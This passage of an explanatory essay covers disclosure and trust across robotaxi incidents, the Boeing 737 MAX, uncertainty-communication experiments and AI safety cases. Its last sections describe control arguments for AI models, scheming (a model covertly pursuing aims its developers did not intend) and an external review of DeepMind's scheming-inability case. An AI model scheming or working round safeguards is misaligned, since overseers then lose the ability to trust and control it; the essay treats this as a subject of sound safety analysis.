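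Some delays come from understaffing. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that FDA reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the agency added to its staff. A robotaxi company waiting for a permit could easily mistake a shortage of engineers at the regulator for distrust.

### Why Cruise lost its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

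The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that the video Cruise showed at this meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

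The order gave two separate grounds. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise's silence had made it harder for the DMV to judge the vehicles' safety. The public *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver, which suggests that it had lost confidence in the cars' ability to drive alone but was not trying to shut the company down.

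Cruise disputed the charge and said it had shown the DMV the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. It found that a bad internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly in some meetings. On that account, Cruise's staff did not plan to cut the video short, but none of them pointed out the dragging, which was the most important fact about the crash.

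Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped all its driverless cars nationwide, saying it wanted to earn public trust (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

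### Waymo and the school buses

In every American state, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In late 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of the problem from a news report about a Waymo in Atlanta that had stopped for a bus and then driven around it, near children who were getting off.

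NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 such incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school.

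In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software update in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and some that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions.

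It was less clear whether Waymo would call the fix a recall, which would put the fault on the public record and give NHTSA a formal remedy to check. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it had stopped driving at school times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. Axios reports that it refused to suspend service at school times (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to come off the road because they already had the new software.

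The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. A software fix alone could not have prevented the worker's mistake.

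Austin had counted 23 incidents when the NTSB began investigating in January, according to Education Week (2026). That November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026), although schools were closed for part of that time.

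Waymo kept carrying passengers throughout. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities.

### Does disclosure explain the difference?

Cruise lost its permits after regulators said it had withheld information, while Waymo told regulators about its problems and kept operating. There is good reason to think Waymo's openness helped, though it may not explain the whole difference. Regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them, so a company that hides one fault makes all its other reports less informative.

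Suppose a safe fleet has a serious fault in 10 per cent of months and an unsafe fleet in 80 per cent. If the company reports every fault, a month without a report is 4.5 times as likely with a safe fleet as with an unsafe one (0.9 divided by 0.2). This likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2 if the company hides three-quarters of its faults, because a safe fleet then has no report in 97.5 per cent of months and an unsafe fleet has none in 80 per cent. If the months are independent, five in a row without a report give a combined ratio of more than 1,800 for the company that reports every fault, but less than 3 for the company that hides most of them.

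When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation despite the prompt report. Waymo was less forthcoming in the school-bus case. Its own monitoring had picked up an incident in September, but NHTSA began investigating because of a news report and asked about a recall before Waymo decided on one.

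The two companies also faced different regulators, and that accounts for much of the contrast. NHTSA investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it doesn't license robotaxi services, whereas the DMV can take away a permit. Texas law had prevented cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, so Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stop. It is fairer to compare how each regulator treated the two companies:

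| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main incidents | Car dragged a pedestrian | Cars passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes |
| Was poor disclosure one of the reasons given? | Yes | No |
| NHTSA's response | Investigation, recall of 950 cars and a later penalty for incomplete reports | Investigations and recalls |
| California DMV's response | Suspended all driverless permits | Barred driverless cars from freeways |

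NHTSA initially treated Cruise and Waymo much the same way. The DMV was harsher with Cruise, but on 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and that another incident involved police vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

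Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reported that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars that June because they might enter closed construction zones. The DMV said that the cars had kept entering them despite earlier corrections. Regulators therefore seem to lose patience with repairs that don't work, as well as with companies that hide things.

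Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every city, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The freeway restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

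Even when we compare decisions by the same regulator, at least three other explanations remain. The first is the severity of the harm, since a Cruise car had dragged an injured woman along a street. The second is the nature of the fault. The DMV could deal with Waymo's freeway problems by banning it from freeways, but it couldn't have kept Cruise's cars away from pedestrians, who were almost everywhere they drove. The third is that the DMV was already losing patience with Cruise. It had asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023. KQED reported at the time that the suspension followed other recent crashes and growing public opposition.

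The strongest evidence that disclosure mattered is that the DMV listed Cruise's silence as a separate ground for suspension and federal authorities later penalised the company specifically for its reports. But the DMV's first ground might have been enough to suspend the permits. A comparison of two companies can't show whether Cruise would have kept them if it had described the dragging on the first morning.

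### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators also have to decide whether to trust each other. Countries certifying a foreign airliner usually check selected points themselves and rely on the regulator in the country that makes it for the rest. For Boeing's 737 MAX, that regulator was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the plane in March 2017.

The FAA had in turn delegated much of the work to Boeing, whose own employees could approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf. The FAA had long relied on delegation while American airlines built up an excellent safety record. But delegation makes the certificate depend on whether the company tells the regulator which parts of a design deserve a closer look.

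Boeing did not do so for a piece of flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds and made it more powerful. It could act on a reading from a single sensor. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training about this change. As a result, the manuals and training for airlines left out MCAS. (A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.)

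On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, an automated flight control system, on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots what to do if the nose dropped but let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

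China grounded the plane the next day, and the European Union did so the day after that. On 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the plane. It grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data showed similarities between the flight paths, but most other countries had already done so.

Two similar crashes of a new model within five months are alarming whoever certified it, so this could have been simple caution. Other regulators' later actions are better evidence of lost trust. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, without delegating any of that work to the Americans, and would also review the design more widely. It flew its own tests and cleared the plane in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Canada also did its own tests and added its own requirements. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights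 with the plane until January 2023, though poor relations with the United States may have contributed to that delay.

In October 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Its engineers therefore had little chance of noticing the danger, however honest they were. This made the FAA's certificate less useful to other regulators, who couldn't easily tell which other parts of the plane the FAA had examined properly and so had good reason to look for themselves.

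The FAA reduced its trust in Boeing too. In 2019 it stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. In September 2025 it gave some of that work back, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement is close to calibration in practice, because the FAA can compare the planes Boeing passes with those the FAA checks itself.

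### What vehicle rules ask for

Rules for self-driving cars also have to settle how much to check before the cars are in use and how much to check afterwards. Britain does more beforehand than the United States does at federal level:

| | Before the cars are in use | Once they are on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (Automated Vehicles Act 2024) | Government authorises each type of vehicle as self-driving | Government monitors performance and can suspend authorisation; independent inspectors investigate incidents |
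| United States, federal | Maker declares that the vehicle meets safety standards | Companies report crashes; NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls |
| California | DMV issues permits for testing and deployment | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke permits |

The British Act allows a vehicle to count as self-driving only if it drives safely enough and has an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must set out what "safely enough" means in a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In June 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the principles should contain and how to measure performance against them. It aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

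No single kind of evidence is enough under this scheme. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose recommendations shaped the Act, wanted each company to submit a safety case, a single argument based on tests, records and engineering analysis. Having officials examine it gives the public something like the independent check that most of the British workshop participants valued. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

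The main federal rule on crash reporting in the United States, an order NHTSA issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Since June 2025, they have had five days instead of one to report the most serious. The order produced the crash data used in the insurers' study of Waymo. But it did not require Waymo to report the times its cars passed school buses without hitting anyone, because those were not crashes. NHTSA learned of these incidents from the news, and Austin could count them only because its buses had cameras.

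Crash reports are good evidence of harm that has already happened, but they are much less useful for finding dangerous behavior before it hurts someone. On paper, the British scheme should be better at this because its test includes the risk of breaking traffic law. How much better will depend on whether companies have to report violations that nobody else sees.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme that would include independent assessments of companies' safety cases and safety management. The programme would move American practice towards audits, but a company that expected to do badly could stay out.

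Both countries rely heavily on continuing oversight, and the Waymo cases show why. A software update introduced the school-bus fault after Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles. A test or audit in July 2025 could not have found the fault, because that software was not yet on the road.

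## Disclosing uncertainty and bad news

Experiments suggest that admitting a weakness usually reduces trust only slightly, though it can make people less willing to accept a product. Regulators can demand unfavourable facts and penalise a company that hides them, but the public mostly sees what companies and officials choose to publish. The people who write these statements often fear that they will lose trust if they admit a weakness. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) quotes Osman and colleagues, who even argue that openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

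### Ranges and vague warnings

Van der Bles and her colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These were their average ratings on 7-point scales:

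| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning lowered trust in both the number and its source, while the range had no statistically significant effect on either. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the source, while a warning lowered it by 0.21.

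Someone who had taken the figure to be exact should trust it a little less after learning that it isn't, so a small fall in trust is no cause for concern. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They noticed the uncertainty but not how large it was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with.

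In October 2019, the researchers also tested a live BBC News article about unemployment. Some readers saw a rate of 3.9 per cent, and others saw it with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions, the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. However, these readers already thought well of the statisticians, and unemployment figures are not very frightening.

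In spring 2020, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in twelve countries that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. A verbal warning of uncertainty lowered trust in both. Their second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges also had little effect on trust when the figures were forecasts. But in an earlier experiment by other researchers, people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths.

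Average responses also hide disagreement among people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Doubt that the evidence does not support

Officials can also overstate uncertainty. In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had reported the scientific consensus that there is no link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* quotes the new version, which said studies had "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

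*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), by the psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues, tested the change on 2,989 American adults, who read the old version, the new version or neither. BNITM's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations* reports that people who read the new version thought side effects more likely, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

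This experiment is weak evidence against honest disclosure. Researchers can almost never rule out a small effect, so "not ruled out" would be true of nearly any vaccine and illness, and it gives readers no idea how likely the link is. The new page also accused health authorities of ignoring evidence, which alone could have lowered trust in the CDC. The researchers want officials to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence and do not oppose openness, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

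### Facts that make a product look worse

Telling people that a number is disappointing is harder than giving them a range to show how precisely it is known. In 2021, Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this kind of disclosure in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, using descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine and more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, gives examples of the wording. Some descriptions were open about drawbacks, such as the vaccine being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others offered vague reassurance, calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

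Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced willingness almost as much, and Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that it also weakened trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

It is reasonable to want a vaccine less if it is less safe and less effective than a familiar one, so the fall in willingness doesn't show that openness was a mistake. Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and points out that officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having.

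Petersen also expects the extra trust to help later vaccination campaigns. That is plausible, but *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* gives some reason for doubt. In an experiment with about 1,700 people, one group ended up trusting science about half a standard deviation more than the other, yet its intention to get vaccinated was slightly lower (by 0.17 standard deviations). The experiment concerned science in general, not a particular health authority, so it doesn't refute Petersen. But officials shouldn't assume that trust gained through honesty will increase vaccination.

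Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared realistic official messages with balanced versions that followed five rules: inform people instead of persuading them, give both benefits and harms, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. In the first study, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 read about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, simply called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced one gave trial results and the frequency of common side effects, and admitted that nobody knew how long immunity would last. In the second study, 1,034 people read about building a new nuclear power plant. Readers rated trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

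| Topic | Message | Trustworthiness of the information | Trustworthiness of its producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Persuasive | 5.28 | 5.16 |
| Vaccines | Balanced | 5.39 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power | Persuasive | 4.70 | 4.35 |
| Nuclear power | Balanced | 4.92 | 4.63 |

The differences for vaccines could easily be due to chance, but those for nuclear power probably aren't. In both studies, the balanced text helped most with people who started out sceptical. Only the keenest supporters of vaccination, about 14 per cent of that sample, rated the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy.

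The two vaccine messages led to similar intentions to get vaccinated. In the nuclear study, however, people who read the persuasive message supported the plant more, even though they found the message less trustworthy. The researchers hadn't asked about support beforehand, so they can't say whether the persuasive message raised it or the balanced message lowered it. They also changed several things at once, so the studies don't show which of the five rules mattered.

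### When the first estimate is too optimistic

Most of these experiments ended without giving participants worse news. Stedtnitz and her colleagues added a second stage to test whether admitting uncertainty protects a communicator when the news gets worse. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people in the UK an estimate of either the effectiveness or the safety of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single figure, some also saw a range, and some saw a range with an explanation of why the estimate could not be more exact. Later in the same survey, everyone in these groups learned that the true figure was at the pessimistic end of the range. For example, the rate of serious side effects had risen from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

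The ranges did not reduce people's initial willingness to get vaccinated. The only clear drawback was that people who read the explanation as well as the range rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a 7-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the optimistic figure. The result for safety was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant.

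People who had seen a range were also more likely to say that the bad news was what they had expected, which may explain the result. Even without a range, 36 per cent said this about the safety update, so a threefold rise in a small risk apparently didn't seem like much of a change to them. Participants were also keen on vaccines, and the two stages were minutes rather than months apart.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found a similar pattern among 328 British adults. A government representative announced how effective a vaccine was, either with certainty or while admitting uncertainty, and participants then received conflicting information. Those who had heard the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further. The difference in intention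 was 0.34 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.12 to 0.56 because the study was small.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from people's reports of their own reactions. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 61 per cent felt that important information had been missing, and 91 per cent blamed incomprehensible communication. People who already disliked the vaccines might blame the messages in any case, but the complaints about incomprehensible communication suggest that a full account may not help if people cannot understand it.

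### Reporting one's own failures

An organisation with bad news can announce it before a journalist or regulator does, a tactic that researchers call "stealing thunder". *Softening the blow* (2014) found that the same bad news did considerably less damage to companies without a good reputation when they disclosed it themselves than when a third party did, apparently because disclosing it made them seem more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who disclosed the news.

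The benefit also depends on the audience. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), announcing the problem first helped when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, so a company that advertises its candour may gain less from it. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture, but six pairs are too few to show where it fails.

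A manager who expects a fault to stay secret still has a reason to hide it, and a simple calculation shows when that reason wins. Suppose reporting the fault would do damage *A* to the company's reputation, and discovery by someone else would do damage *B*. If the chance of discovery is *d*, hiding the fault has an expected cost of *dB*. A company that cares only about its reputation will report the fault only if:

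*d* > *A* / *B*

If discovery by an outsider does twice as much damage as disclosure, the company will keep quiet whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. Inspections raise that chance, and regulators can also punish the concealment itself, as American authorities did with Cruise.

### Should communicators use whatever persuades best?

If a technology saves lives, every person who puts off using it bears a risk that they could have avoided. The nuclear study suggests that one-sided messages can win more support than balanced ones. Some people conclude that communicators should pick whichever true facts persuade best. Nobody can report everything, they may add, so every message is selective anyway. Their argument has four premises:

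1. The technology does more good than harm for the people who would use it.
2. The communicators know this, and their audience is less likely to reach the right conclusion from a balanced account.
3. One-sided evidence persuades more people than balanced evidence.
4. The benefits of persuading them outweigh the harm from selecting the evidence, including any later loss of trust.

The first premise is often true on average but false for some of the audience. Parents needed to know about Dengvaxia's risk to children who had never had dengue, however many other children it protected. People also need different facts for different decisions. A robotaxi passenger may want to know the chance of injury on one trip, while a city deciding whether to license the fleet needs to know how the cars behave around ambulances.

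Whether people have a right to such facts depends partly on the kind of decision. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some countries treat vaccination as an individual medical decision that requires informed consent, while others treat it as a public health policy and can make it compulsory. Someone who agrees because an official left out a relevant risk has not given informed consent.

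Selective evidence threatens calibration through the second premise. A communicator who selects facts could also make a persuasive case for many unsafe products. If the case would look equally good whether or not the product was safe, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it provides no evidence of safety. People who know this will ignore the case, while others will trust safe and unsafe products alike.

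Suppose a one-sided campaign persuades 80 per cent of people to use a technology, whether it is good or bad. A balanced campaign persuades 75 per cent if the technology is good but only 30 per cent if it is bad. Let *q* be the chance that the communicators are right to think it good, *b* the benefit to each user if they are right, and *h* the harm to each user if they are wrong. The expected results per person are:

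one-sided: 0.80*qb* − 0.80(1 − *q*)*h*

balanced: 0.75*qb* − 0.30(1 − *q*)*h*

Balance does better when the ratio of harm to benefit, *h*/*b*, is greater than *q* / (10(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the probability that the communicators are right. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, the harm must be more than nine-tenths of the benefit. At 99 per cent, it must be more than 9.9 times the benefit. These percentages are invented, but they show that much of the disagreement is about how reliable the communicators are. An agency with strong trial data has a better case for being selective than a company judging its own product.

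Some persuasion uses no safety evidence. Wolsko and Marino (2026), in *Incorporating public values into public health communications*, showed several pro-vaccine messages to 1,170 unvaccinated Americans in spring 2021. Messages that affirmed people's distrust of the government and their worries about personal liberty slightly increased trust and the likelihood of vaccination. Such messages would work just as well for a bad vaccine, though they may make sceptics more willing to look at the evidence.

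The fourth premise is hard to defend if people are likely to discover what communicators left out. Batteux and colleagues' results suggest that overconfidence does some damage even within a single experiment. The withdrawal of the *Reactor Safety Study*'s summary shows that overconfidence can also fail publicly.

Defenders of selective disclosure can reply that caveats delay benefits. In a country of 50 million adults, a caveat that deters 1 per cent of them leaves 500,000 people unprotected during an epidemic, and some may die before any loss of trust would have mattered. Those deaths are more certain than a future scandal. Many people will also give a one-in-a-million side effect more weight than it deserves, so a balanced message can leave them with a less accurate belief than simple reassurance would. This reply is strongest when time is short, the evidence is good and the omitted risk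 is tiny.

Even then, communicators may be able to be both open and persuasive. Neither the balanced vaccine message nor Stedtnitz and colleagues' ranges measurably reduced intentions. An official can also give the full facts and then recommend the vaccine, a combination that Kerr and colleagues suggest for future research. Böhm advises officials to accompany any uncertainty with a clear recommendation.

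Experiments can estimate how many people a particular caveat deters, at least in their stated intentions, but they can't determine how many lives would justify withholding a relevant fact from someone deciding about her own body. The long-term harm from selective disclosure is also unknown, because nobody has randomly assigned some regions to balanced campaigns and others to one-sided ones, then followed both through several crises.

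### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that society should aim for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. This means trusting the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which is close to calibrated trust. Communicators should therefore try to be competent, honest and reliable, and give others evidence to judge whether they are. O'Neill also warns that transparency alone can bury people in information they can't assess.

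By O'Neill's standard that trust should be well placed, a balanced message that lowers support for a nuclear plant has not necessarily failed, because the earlier support may have rested on too little information. The CDC's new page fails because it made people trust well-tested vaccines less without giving them a good reason. But someone could accept O'Neill's standard and still think that saving lives matters more in an emergency.

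### Rewriting a reassuring sentence

A robotaxi company might tell passengers:

> Our cars are far safer than human drivers, so you can relax and enjoy the ride.

Any company could write this, whatever its record. Waymo's figures allow a more informative version: 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for average human drivers, or about 2.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Few passengers think in millions of miles, but a million ten-mile trips come to ten million miles, so each rate can be multiplied by ten:

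> At the rates so far, a million ten-mile trips in our cars would involve about 7 crashes that injure someone, compared with 26 to 38 for average human drivers in the same areas. Our cars have not driven far enough to show whether they also reduce deaths.

The absolute numbers show that injury crashes are rare with either kind of driver, which "82 per cent fewer" would not. The range shows how much the comparison depends on unreported crashes. Writing "an estimated 38" would hide that uncertainty, since van der Bles and colleagues found that people hardly notice the word "estimated". Adding that the figure "could be higher or lower" would probably reduce trust without telling readers how far off the figure might be. The same sentence should mention the gap in the evidence about deaths, because many passengers will read no further.

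A second sentence should say that the figures come from the company's own records, and that an insurers' research institute, using company data, found a similar result for injuries. A third should explain that the count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

The company could also put the numbers in a fact box, a compact table of benefits and harms. Felgendreff, Betsch and Renkewitz found in *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions* that showing a vaccine's benefits this way can make vaccination seem less risky and not vaccinating seem riskier. Robotaxi passengers might react differently, so the company should test the box on them first. It should also remind careful drivers that their own risk when driving may well be lower than the human average in the box.

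## Presenting an AI safety case honestly

Robotaxi companies can show passengers an injury record, but developers of general-purpose AI models have nothing comparable, because the same model may write software for one user and answer medical questions for the next. Developers have to combine several partial kinds of evidence and explain why they are enough. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this in a document called a safety case.

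### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts, which in plain words are:

- The claim says what "safe enough" means, for example that the yearly chance of a disaster is below some limit.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
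- The evidence includes test results, expert reviews and forecasts.
- The stated limits say which version of the system the case covers, who can use it and how, and when the case stops being valid.

A safety case must make an argument, so neither a folder of test results nor a checklist of good practice is one. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces her otherwise.

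A safety case's stated limits are easy to overlook. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. The report did not cover disasters in which people deliberately used the models to do harm. Quoting the claim without this limit could give the impression that the models were safe in general.

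Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four types of argument that a developer might make:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers thought of the main ways it might, and got the best out of the model when they tried them |
| Control | The model could not cause one while the safeguards around it are in place | The safeguards withstand the best strategy that a model or user could find |
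| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves in use as it did in tests |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers are at least as reliable as human decision-makers |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Testers can check an inability or control argument by making the model try as hard as it can. A trustworthiness argument is harder to check because it concerns what the model will do when nobody is testing it.

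### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The plane's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had helped to write its safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The review found that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

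The people who produced the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's finding that the work therefore became a paperwork exercise. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task was to use old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and nobody was looking for gaps.

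If a document's writers would have concluded "safe" whatever they found, the document has a likelihood ratio of 1, however long it is. The 30 years of flying were real evidence, but much of that evidence came from when the planes were younger. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed faults in the military's safety cases, including ignoring the effects of age, obscure language, excessive length and audits that checked only the process.

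The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF aircraft, recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Clymer and colleagues go further and suggest that reviewers of an AI system read both the developer's safety case and a separate risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Renaming alone might change little, but a separate risk case gives a second team a reason to look for flaws.

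AI developers face a similar temptation because of when they write their safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes recent arguments about AI alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) as justifications made after development, when a model is ready for use. By then the company has spent a great deal on the model and wants to release it. In some other industries, engineers begin the safety case before they build anything and keep updating it.

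The Nimrod safety case was badly made, but a single example doesn't show that safety cases fail in general. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics have long warned that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

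The first step of the case was the claim that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second was test results suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

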